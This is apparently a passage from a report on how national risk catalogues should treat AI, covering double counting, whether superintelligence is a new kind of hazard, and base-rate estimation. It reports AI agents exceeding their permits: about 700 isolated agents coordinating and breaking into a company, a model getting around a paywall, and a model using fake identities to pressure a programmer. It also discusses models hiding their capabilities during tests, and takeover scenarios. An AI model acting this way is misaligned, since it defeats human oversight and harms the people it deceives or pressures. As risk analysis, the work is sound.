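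In this story, AI is an underlying driver for about fifteen years and an amplifier on the day of the attack, and it never has to escape anyone's control. A catalogue whose only AI entry is loss of control would not cover the story. A catalogue with separate entries for unemployment, disinformation, surveillance and cyberattack would cover every part of it, but each might be rated well short of a catastrophe.

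The weak point is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a crisis to spread quickly, but not to expect that recovery would be impossible, and the world's economies recovered from Covid-19. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version that is much easier to defend, in which accumulated harms produce a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

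Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects and work out what they add up to. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage, because taking it seriously would lead to better monitoring. This is too optimistic, because the paper sets no threshold for how much disruption would be too much, and without one, the people doing the monitoring wouldn't know when to act.

The two types would still need different monitoring. For a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh proposes central oversight of advanced AI development, similar to the system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. For an accumulative one, separate bodies would watch particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

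### Six risks and seven dimensions

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a finer classification. It covers six risks that could cause several million deaths or severely disrupt the world's social and political order, and describes each one along seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether someone means to cause harm
- Competency: whether the harm comes from AI doing something well or from AI failing
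- Entity: whether people, AI or both are responsible
- Polarity: whether one agent is involved or many
- Linearity: whether the causes form a simple chain or include feedback
- Reach: whether the harm stays with those involved ("internal") or affects outsiders ("external")
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect of AI or a consequence of some earlier effect

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
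|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Cyberattack | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent or variable | Variable | Many | Non-linear | Internal | First or variable |
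| Environmental harm | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | External | First |
| Geopolitical conflict | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | External | Second |

Gradual loss of control has two values in two of the columns because Chin's summary table and the discussion of that risk disagree.

The dimensions are useful for choosing countermeasures. Checking customers' identities, for example, can help against deliberate misuse but not against accidents. Some of the values Chin assigns are hard to accept, though. Chin gives biological attacks an internal reach, meaning their effects fall mainly on those directly involved, but a pandemic kills people all over the world who had nothing to do with the attack or the AI behind it. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

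The six risks also cover all three roles. Sudden loss of control is a hazard, and the two kinds of attack are existing hazards that AI amplifies. Geopolitical conflict comes closest to a driver, because the race to build AI destabilizes relations between countries until almost any incident could start a war.

Chin also maps a causal pathway for each risk. The one for a biological attack runs as follows:

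1. A developer builds a biological design tool, which is AI software for designing things such as proteins, and makes it available.
2. Someone who wants to cause harm uses it to help design a dangerous pathogen.
3. The attacker produces the pathogen.
4. The attacker releases it.
5. People fall ill and die.

Each step is a chance to intervene. Developers can limit the tool's capabilities, and governments can make a pandemic less likely or less severe. AI also leaves much of the work to the attacker. A design tool helps most with the second step, and somebody still has to do the laboratory work in the third. Chin compares the pathway to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. The attacker had sophisticated equipment and knew how to grow, purify and dry the spores.

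Chin calls the AI model the hazard in this pathway, because its abilities could do harm or good depending on who uses them. On the UN list, the hazard would be the pathogen. The same attack could therefore go under AI in one catalogue and under pandemics in another, and a catalogue that followed both practices would include it twice.

### Counting the same danger twice

A hypothetical example illustrates the problem. Suppose a catalogue gives engineered pandemics a 2% chance over some period, and AI plays an essential part in 1.5 of those 2 percentage points. The AI entry also gets 2%, consisting of the same 1.5 points plus 0.5 for other AI catastrophes. For simplicity, assume that at most one of these catastrophes happens.

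| What happens | Chance | In the pandemic entry | In the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic without AI | 0.5% | 0.5% | – |
| Engineered pandemic with AI | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Other AI catastrophe | 0.5% | – | 0.5% |
| Total | 2.5% | 2% | 2% |

Adding the two entries gives 4%, which is 60% too high, because the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens is 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.5%. Anyone who needs a single figure for all catastrophic risks together, as the US Congress did in its 2022 law, could easily make this mistake.

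An editor might avoid counting AI-enabled pandemics twice by deleting the AI entry and leaving AI inside the pandemic entry. The total then falls to 2%, which is too low because it omits the 0.5% for other AI catastrophes, probably including loss of control.

A reader would also miss the common cause, seeing only a pandemic entry even though AI is involved in 2 of the 2.5 points. If AI also contributed to the entries for cyberattacks and nuclear war, three departments would each see only their own part of the problem. One new model could increase all three risks in the same month, and departments that treated them as independent would underestimate the chance of facing two emergencies at once.

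Health statisticians have had this problem for years. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, cite a worldwide study that attributed deaths from oesophageal cancer to five risk factors: smoking (39.1%), alcohol (31.8%), a diet low in fruit (19.0%), high body mass index (18.6%) and chewing tobacco (7.3%). These shares add up to 115.8%, even before counting any other cause. The total exceeds 100% because some people had more than one risk factor, such as smoking and drinking, and their deaths counted towards each.

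Lee and Wu solve this by showing the overlap separately. They attribute 19.7% of deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid (a stimulant made from areca nuts) alone, 27.1% to the two in combination and 34.7% to neither, which adds up to 100%. If everyone stopped chewing betel quid, deaths would fall by 45.6%, because this would prevent both the deaths due to betel quid alone and those due to the combination. Perfect safeguards on AI would likewise remove up to 2 points of risk in the made-up example, not just the 0.5 outside the pandemic entry. The reduction might be smaller because some attackers would succeed without AI.

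The full version of this method requires seven numbers for two risk factors and 63 for five. Lee and Wu admit that their assumptions are hard to check even for cancer, where doctors have records of many thousands of deaths. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so any figure for an overlap is a rough judgement and should be labelled as one.

### Separate, cross-cutting or linked entries

A separate AI entry makes one department responsible for the subject and provides a place for a loss-of-control scenario. Used on its own, though, it leads to double counting and may lead AI specialists to write a second pandemic plan that is worse than the health ministry's.

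A cross-cutting entry lists AI as a factor in every other hazard it affects, much as the UK already requires for chronic risks. This keeps pandemics with specialists and avoids double counting, but it leaves out the remaining 0.5 points. It also handles accumulative catastrophes badly, because no department is responsible for adding up the small effects.

The best arrangement is to have both, with links between them. A good model is the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths and disability around the world. As *Estimating global injuries morbidity and mortality* explains, the study assigns each death one underlying cause from a list of non-overlapping causes. Researchers then estimate how much of the burden each risk factor explains. They count a lung cancer death once, as lung cancer, and calculate smoking's share separately.

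An AI catalogue built this way would count each scenario under only one entry. AI-enabled pandemics would stay in the pandemic entry, where they would make up 1.5 percentage points of the 2%. The AI entry would show its own 0.5% and a link to the 1.5% under pandemics. The total would exclude the linked figure, so 2% and 0.5% would correctly add up to 2.5%.

But the AI entry would look small. A minister who saw only the home figures would rate AI a quarter as risky as engineered pandemics, even though AI is involved in just as many points. The catalogue would therefore have to show both AI figures side by side and mark which one counts toward the total.

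Some scenarios could also fit under two entries. If an AI system beyond anyone's control released a pathogen, doctors would treat the event as a pandemic. It still belongs under loss of control, because ending the outbreak would not bring the system under control. If a person planned the attack and used AI as a tool, the event fits better under pandemics.

Links work less well for drivers. If AI weakens trust or leaves hospitals dependent on one system, it affects almost every entry, and any percentage would be guesswork. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen diagrammed such effects and found that tension between states, which an AI arms race could worsen, affects five of the six sources of existential risk they considered, though they call this conclusion highly uncertain. It would be more honest to describe AI's effects as a driver in words rather than percentages, both in the AI entry and wherever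 an official assesses a community's vulnerability.

All this takes more work than a single entry, and the links need regular updating. When forecasters lower their estimates after a laboratory trial, for example, the pandemic and AI entries both have to change. An editor with little time could start with only the links to engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and nuclear war, which probably matter most.

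## Whether superintelligence is a new kind of hazard

An AI system that escaped human control would be a hazard in its own right, but it could still be a new example of a known kind of hazard, as Covid-19 was. The virus was new, but it spread from person to person much as other respiratory viruses do, and governments fought it with tests, quarantine and vaccines, so it could be added to the catalogues as a new entry under an existing category.

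### What would make the category new

A hazard might need its own category because it has a different cause, because it does harm in a different way, or because people have to manage it differently. Nuclear weapons met all three criteria in 1945. Their energy came from splitting atoms, their radiation went on killing people long after the blast, and governments came to rely on deterrence, treaties and inspections to control them.

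Planners care most about how a hazard can be managed. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have unrelated causes but can share part of a plan. A blackout affects a hospital the same way whether a storm or a saboteur caused it, but engineers who treat sabotage like storm damage may repair the line and have it cut again the next day.

The case that superintelligence is a new kind of hazard rests on six premises:

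- It pursues goals and can plan around defences.
- It could plan better than the people who manage it.
- It could improve or copy itself quickly.
- It is general, so its harm need not follow one pathway.
- It may allow no recovery, so nobody can learn from a first event.
- Identifiable firms build it deliberately, for its benefits.

All six assume that someone can build a superintelligence.

### Instrumental goals

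The usual argument for expecting a superintelligence to plan around defences comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A very capable system could have almost any final goal, including a trivial one such as making paperclips.
2. A few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.
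3. A superintelligence would therefore probably pursue these "instrumental" goals, whatever its final goal was.
4. People can switch the system off, change its goal or use the same resources themselves, so it would have a reason to plan around them.

The argument does not assume that the machine is malicious. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) retells the paperclip story, in which the machine might begin innocently by predicting the stock market to pay for factories. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) cites a similar argument by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in which a machine whose only goal is to play good chess hoards the world's resources to play it better.

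If the argument is right, a superintelligence differs from a flood or any other natural hazard because it could change its behaviour in response to defences against it, as a burglar may well do when a camera is installed.

The obvious objection is that risk managers already deal with adversaries that plan, such as burglars, terrorists and hostile states. When airports screened passengers for guns, attackers tried explosives hidden in shoes. Security services have always dealt with this sort of adaptation, and the UK already scores attackers by their intent and capability.

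Analysts have not had to deal with an adversary created by accident. Terrorists have human needs and usually publish their demands, and analysts can compare them with earlier groups. A superintelligence might have a goal that nobody chose and nobody can work out, which would make it much harder to predict what it would do or what it would accept in place of that goal.

The weakest step in Bostrom's argument is the third. Owning a tea plantation would help someone who wants a cup of tea, but buying one isn't worth the trouble. Similarly, a system with a modest goal might have some reason to acquire resources but a stronger reason not to. The argument works best for goals that are never finished, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and for systems so capable that acquiring more resources takes them very little effort. Some researchers whom Barrett and Baum cite go further and expect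 sufficiently intelligent minds to become cooperative, but plans should not rely on this.

### What AI agents did in 2026

AI agents already take unauthorised steps when these help with a task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the Hugging Face hack that the sponsors of the American shutdown bill cited. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 of them communicated through a shared message board and pursued goals that they could not have achieved individually.

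A smaller incident fits the argument about instrumental goals even better. According to a list of related incidents in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude was working on an internal statistics project when it requested an access token and got around a paywall to collect vote totals from the state of Georgia. Nobody had asked it to do this, but the data were useful for the task. The list also includes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer to approve malicious code.

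These incidents are good evidence that present systems will sometimes get past a barrier, or a person, in pursuit of a goal, but we can infer little from them about what a superintelligence would want. The Georgia case involved a task that people had set, and it does not show that the model had a lasting goal of its own or would have resisted being switched off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

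The same report describes behaviour that undermines human control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Some models can detect when they are being tested and may hide their capabilities. A virus in a laboratory can't do this, so warning signs may be less reliable for AI than for viruses.

### Planning better than the people in charge

Most security measures depend on defenders foreseeing roughly what an attacker will try. Defenders might be unable to do this with a superintelligence, since planning is presumably one of the tasks at which it would outperform the best humans.

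People already live with organisations that plan better than any individual. No one person could organise a moon landing or run a worldwide supply chain, and an oil company may employ far more geologists than the ministry that regulates it. Governments still tax and inspect such companies, and occasionally break them up.

Governments can oversee companies partly because companies consist of people. Employees leak documents, resign and testify in court, and a ministry can hire a company's geologists. Thousands of copies of one AI model might do none of these things. Google DeepMind's standard for superintelligence is outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, so a system that met it would be ahead of most organisations as well as most people.

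One of the main disputes is whether AI could outperform the best human teams by a wide margin. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good forecasters with simple tools are already close to the limit of what anyone can know. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) reply that human brains evolved for life on the savanna rather than for forecasting, so it would be a strange coincidence if people had reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and that people will have AI tools too.

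Good planning may also not be enough. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, points out that snakes bite about five million people a year and kill around 100,000 of them, though their brains are much smaller than ours. Even a brilliant plan may need physical things that take time to make. If it required a radio transmitter every thousand feet around the world, defenders would have some time to notice and interfere, which Sotos calls a window of vulnerability. A system could try to hide until the window closed, but building things makes hiding harder.

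An AI system that could plan better than the organisations in charge of it would be a new kind of hazard, but no present system does so in all areas.

### Copying and self-improvement

Copying is the less novel of the two parts of the third premise. Viruses copy themselves, and Sotos gives a generation time of about ten hours for the virus that causes Covid-19. Computer worms have spread from machine to machine for decades without any intelligence. Viruses also evolve to evade immunity and drugs, so health ministries are already familiar with hazards that change in response to defences.

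Evolution does not plan, however, so a virus cannot study a vaccine and start a research programme to defeat it. Hostile states can research ways to defeat defences, and this is most of what weapons laboratories do, but a better missile does not make its designers more intelligent. Good's "intelligence explosion" would improve the designer as well as the design. That would be new if it happened, and it is the part of the premise on which there is now some evidence.

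METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR staff (about two and a half full-time equivalents) spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

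The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

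METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that nobody knows how well it applies to messier work.

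A doubling may understate how much AI is helping. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. The calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from using more training compute and from discovering methods that get more out of the same compute. If compute grows no faster than before, the discoveries must come roughly two to three times as fast to double progress overall.
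2. Discoveries need researchers' labour and also computers for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the discoveries therefore needs between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9 times the labour.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore settles on a boost of about ten times.

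Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, although Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve. The figure also depends heavily on the second step, because if experiments matter more than labour, the boost to labour would have to be larger to explain the same progress.

Cotra also says that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, and some people close to the subject had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one.)

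Even so, people still run the process. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D, but agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The assessment supports the idea that AI can help to improve AI quickly, but it does not establish that a system can improve itself without people, or how far such a process would go.

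### Many pathways and no second chance

A superintelligence would differ from hazards such as floods and lava flows because it could in principle choose whichever method of killing people met the least resistance. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse*, a survey that compares AI with solar flares, supervolcanoes and pandemics, finds that how a disaster would unfold is hardest to predict for AI.

Nuclear war, like superintelligence, can do harm in many ways, including fire, radiation and famine. But these all begin with explosions, so planners can work through them in order. A hostile state is more like a superintelligence because it can choose between an invasion, a blockade and a cyberattack, and can change its plans. Military planners are therefore already used to threats that can take many forms.

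Sotos argues that the routes to harm are fewer than they seem. Like RAND, he stresses that AI can do harm only through something else, which he calls a "peripheral system". Examples include weapons, laboratories, power grids and words. Stalin's security apparatus killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938, which Stalin could not have done with only Switzerland's institutions. A new superintelligence would at first have only the peripheral systems that people had already built. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom, argues that the risks people associate with very general AI can be understood through "narrow" tasks that are already well understood. The skills that worry Bostrom include hacking, social manipulation and technology research. Researchers can test a model for each of these without settling what general intelligence is.

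Both arguments make generality more manageable without removing it. Securing laboratories helps against a machine that would have used one, but the machine may then use another method.

The fifth premise, that there may be no recovery and so no learning, applies to any existential catastrophe, including a large enough asteroid impact. A first AI disaster could also be small enough to recover and learn from. Investigators have already learned from the Hugging Face incident, just as aviation investigators learn from crashes.

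Superintelligence differs from hazards such as asteroid impacts in how the damage might become permanent. After an impact, survivors could rebuild if they had enough food and people, but a superintelligence might actively stop them. Barrett and Baum use Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to give a system "complete world domination", and a system with that lead could prevent recovery for as long as it chose. A worldwide tyranny could do the same, so this feature is not unique to superintelligence, although a tyranny might not last as long because tyrants die and their successors fight over power.

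### A hazard with a manufacturer

Unlike earthquakes, AI is a product that companies build because people will pay for it. This is the least original of the six premises, since dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors also have owners, serve useful purposes and can kill many people. The UN hazard list has a type for technological hazards.

This premise is the most hopeful one because governments can regulate a hazard that people have to build before it exists. They can require tests or a licence, or forbid the project. Barrett and Baum suggest review boards for risky research, but warn that a board in one country might have no authority over projects in others and might miss secret ones.

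The commercial incentives also make the other premises harder to deal with. A country facing a hostile army does not usually have a domestic industry that profits from strengthening it. METR's assessment involved a milder version of this conflict of interest, because the company under examination supplied the data and decided what the public could read. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its future access to companies.

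### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is an exceptional hazard. They consider it a "normal" technology in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to have large effects on the economy. They argue that society can treat AI as it has treated other powerful general-purpose technologies.

The main argument is that a new capability goes through several stages before it has its effects, and each stage takes time, however clever the model is. Someone first has to turn the model into a useful product. People then have to learn how to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone knows how costly that is. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in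 the developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make careful institutions slow to adopt AI.

Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Many limits on AI's power, such as laws and the need for real-world experiments, lie outside the system, so an AI system could not remove them by redesigning itself. They also argue that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

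Alexander and colleagues object that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the boldest will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may hesitate to adopt a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, often without any decision by the hospital. In a fast scenario, the important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies can use their own models for research even if hospitals are slow to adopt them.

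They also reject the claim that "superintelligence" is incoherent. The same reasoning would imply that no machine can be larger than a human, because size could mean height, weight or volume, and it is unclear whether a long thin snake is larger than a person. Yet everyone agrees that a jumbo jet is larger. This answers the argument from definitions well. It has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor's other point, that power matters more than intelligence, because a very intelligent system with no access to anything has little power.

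Events since 2025 have counted more against Narayanan and Kapoor than against their opponents. They wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and METR's figures make that much harder to maintain, even though people are still in charge of the process. Their main thesis is about effects on society, though, and they have said that breakthroughs in capability should not count against it. The Hugging Face incident is a bigger problem for their position, because those agents broke into a real company during testing, before anyone had deployed them. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's risks arise when people deploy it and not while they develop it, which would leave time to respond.

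The case against treating AI as a new kind of hazard is still strong for most of what AI does now. A catalogue entry on fraud or biased hiring software does not need a new category. And if control is easy to achieve, a superintelligence could be a very powerful machine that people manage by ordinary means, like a reactor. The disagreement about novelty is therefore partly about how well control will work.

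### One more dangerous actor

Sotos accepts that superintelligence may be possible but thinks it would hardly matter, because so many people can already do terrible things. Suppose that N people could each end civilisation, and that each has the same small probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does it is then approximately:

median lifetime ≈ 0.69 ÷ (N × P)

If each of 3,000 molecular biologists has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median time until one occurs is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one biologist would shorten that by only 28 days. If there were already 30,000 biologists, it would shorten the median by less than seven hours. The reduction shrinks with the square of the number of dangerous actors, so one more makes little difference when there are already many.

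The result depends almost entirely on how dangerous the superintelligence is. The same formula gives very different answers for 3,000 biologists and one machine:

| Yearly chance that the machine ends civilisation | Median lifetime |
|---|---|
| No machine | 231 years |
| One in a million | 231 years, less 28 days |
| One in 10,000 | 224 years |
| 5% | 13 years |

Sotos considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year. Sotos argues that this would add as much risk as about 50,000 more people able to end civilisation, and that such an increase in people is likelier, and would come sooner, than a murderous machine. As a rough guide to how many people might have the skills, Sotos counts about 180,000 who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation each year, its median lifetime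 would be just under four years, and adding the machine would reduce it only to three.

Those numbers are hard to believe. If they had been right from 2015 onwards, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of reaching 2026. Evidently, far fewer people are able and willing to end the world than know genetic techniques, and the fewer dangerous people there are, the more the AI matters. The formula also treats every actor as independent, whereas an AI system might help thousands of people at once or disable the defences against all of them.

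Sotos's argument about priorities is stronger. Better security for laboratories and power grids protects against criminals today and might protect against a superintelligence later. That is a good reason to improve security now, but it does not make criminals and a superintelligence the same kind of hazard.

### Four hazards compared

Superintelligence has more in common with an invasive species than one might expect. In 1935, an identifiable organisation introduced cane toads to Australia for a sensible purpose, to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads multiplied and spread far beyond the cane fields, and nobody has been able to remove them.

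| Feature | Pandemic pathogen | Invasive species | Hostile state | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans around defences | No, but can evolve past them | No | Yes | Probably |
| Plans better than the organisations managing it | No | No | Sometimes | Possibly |
| Copies itself quickly | Yes | Over years | No | Probably |
| Improves its own planning ability | No | No | Slowly | Possibly, and fast |
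| Can choose among unrelated ways to do harm | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Could actively prevent recovery | No | Locally | Yes | Possibly |
| Introduced for its benefits | Rarely | Sometimes | No | Yes |

The entries for superintelligence assume that a superintelligent AI exists and has escaped control. They are judgements, and several would change if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how easy such an AI is to control.

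A hostile state is the closest match, which suggests that planners can learn more from military intelligence than from seismology. But a state can be deterred because it has territory, leaders and a population that it doesn't want to lose. Barrett and Baum include deterrence among the things that might prevent a catastrophe, though it is not obvious what anyone could threaten a superintelligence with, apart from switching it off, and that threat works only while someone can still carry it out. The pathogen and the toads are better guides to what happens after an escape, when the main question is whether anyone can find all the copies.

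### A new combination

Most of the premises hold up against the objections, but in a weaker form. Goal-directed planning, copying, a choice of pathways, manufacture for profit and the possibility of permanent loss are all real features of the danger, but they all have precedents in other hazards. There is no good precedent for a hazard that plans better than the organisations in charge of it, or for one that rapidly improves its own ability to plan. Both are still possibilities, and the evidence from 2026 makes the second more credible but does not show that it will happen.

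Superintelligence is therefore best described as a new combination of known features. Its cause would be new, because no machine has ever pursued a goal of its own against the people who made it. The harm would mostly follow a familiar course, at least at first, because the machine would have to use existing weapons, networks and laboratories. Managing the hazard would require methods that different professions now use separately. Product regulators know how to test something before release, epidemiologists how to trace copies, and security services how to deal with an opponent that adapts, but few officials have had to do all three for the same hazard.

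This is enough to justify a separate entry with its own plan, but not yet a separate category beside geological or biological hazards. A hazard that adapts to its defences can still be technological, as malware directed by a human attacker already is. The case for a new category would become much stronger if a system began to out-plan whole organisations, because testing, tracing and deterrence all require people to anticipate at least some of what it will do.

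## Estimating the likelihood of an event with no precedent

A register entry for superintelligence would need a likelihood. For a flood, officials can start with how often the river has flooded before, but no superintelligence has ever existed, so they have no past cases to count. They could instead use a formula for events that have never happened, break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each, or ask experts and forecasters. Published estimates for AI range from 0.01% to more than 20%, largely because they refer to different events and periods.

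### Why supervolcanoes and asteroids have usable frequencies

Nobody in recorded history has seen a volcanic eruption of the largest class, but such eruptions leave thick layers of ash that geologists can date. Dividing the number of eruptions by the length of the record gives a rate, which Willis and colleagues put at 0.0067% a year. The record has gaps, partly because erosion removes old ash, so the true rate may be somewhat higher or lower.

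Scientists can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth from the craters they leave and from counts of those still in orbit. According to the same RAND assessment, an asteroid about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, hits about once a century. One about 300 metres across hits about every 100,000 years, and one about 3 kilometres across about every 10 million years.

These rates are useful because they barely change. Nothing people did in the last century affected how often supervolcanoes erupt, so an average over a very long period is a good guide to the next thirty years. Superintelligence has no past occurrences from which to calculate a rate, and the technology that might produce it changes every few months.

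### What zero events can say

A record with no events in it still contains some information. The simplest way to use it is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It starts by treating every possible annual probability, from 0 to 100%, as equally plausible. Each year without the event then makes the high values less plausible. After n such years, the chance of the event in the next year is:

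Laplace's rule: 1 ÷ (n + 2)

This is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. A common alternative, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight at the start to probabilities near 0 and 100%. It amounts to adding a single imaginary year, split evenly between the event happening and not happening:

Jeffreys' prior: 0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

After 10 years without an event, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%, that one will happen in the next year, and Jeffreys' prior gives 0.5/11, or 4.5%. After 70 years without an event, these probabilities fall to 1.4% and 0.7%. For AI, the length of the record depends on which year is chosen as the start of the danger.

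| Counting from | Event-free years | Laplace, next year | Jeffreys, next year | Laplace, next 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that launched AI as a field | 70 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 30% |
| 2016, when AlphaGo beat a Go champion | 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 73% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 16.7% | 10% | 86% |

The figures in the last column are not credible, because the formula contains no facts about AI. It would give the same answers for any event, however implausible, that had not happened since counting began in 2016. With a record this short, the result depends mostly on the starting assumption.

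The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is evidence against a high and constant risk. If the annual chance had been 10% since 1956, the probability of no catastrophe in 70 years would be about 0.06%. A ten-year record is much weaker evidence, because with a 10% annual risk, about a third of ten-year periods would pass without a catastrophe.

The bigger problem is assuming that the risk is the same every year. A computer in 1956 could not have taken over anything, so the years before modern AI provide almost no evidence about the risk next year. Under the same assumption, someone in 1944 who counted 5,000 years of history without an atomic bombing would have put the chance of one in 1945 at about 1 in 5,000.

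A risk can grow for a long time without causing a catastrophe. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe doubles every year and was 0.1% last year. The total chance over the past ten years would have been only about 0.2%, so the absence of a catastrophe would be no surprise. But the chance of at least one in the next eight years would be about 43%. These numbers are invented. The risk could equally well fall as safety methods improve, and the past record would be consistent with that too.

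Extinction adds another difficulty, called observation selection, because no observer survives to record it. Anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has never died out, whether the risk has been tiny or enormous.

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that humanity could not have observed its own extinction. Suppose fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have lived to observe anything else, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By that reasoning, humanity's survival is evidence against a very high risk. But if millions of prisoners faced firing squads, a few might survive by luck, and each of them would have the same experience as a prisoner whose marksmen missed deliberately.

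For asteroids, scientists can partly avoid the problem by counting craters on the Moon, which would be there whether or not anyone on Earth had survived. They have no comparable record for AI catastrophes. The problem applies only to extinction, since a disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population would leave survivors to record it. For AI, it probably matters less than the changing technology, because most of those 70 years carried almost no risk.

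### Breaking the event into steps

Engineers have long estimated the chance of accidents that have never happened. A reactor of a new design has no history of meltdowns, but its pumps and valves have known failure rates. Engineers combine these rates in a fault tree, which has the accident at the top and branches down to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and if they are independent, the engineer multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and the engineer calculates the chance that at least one occurs.

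Barrett and Baum built such a tree in 2016 for a superintelligence that arises when an AI system repeatedly improves itself. They call the first such system a "seed AI" and the process of improvement a "takeoff". A catastrophe requires six conditions, all joined by AND gates:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, and the superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
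- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nobody deters it from causing harm.

If any one of these is missing, there is no catastrophe of this type. Barrett and Baum left the probabilities blank because many were highly uncertain and estimating them properly would have taken much more research. The containment branch illustrates the arithmetic. The percentages below for the separate failures are invented, and the calculation assumes the failures are independent.

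| Step | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on a fast takeoff fail | Invented | 20% |
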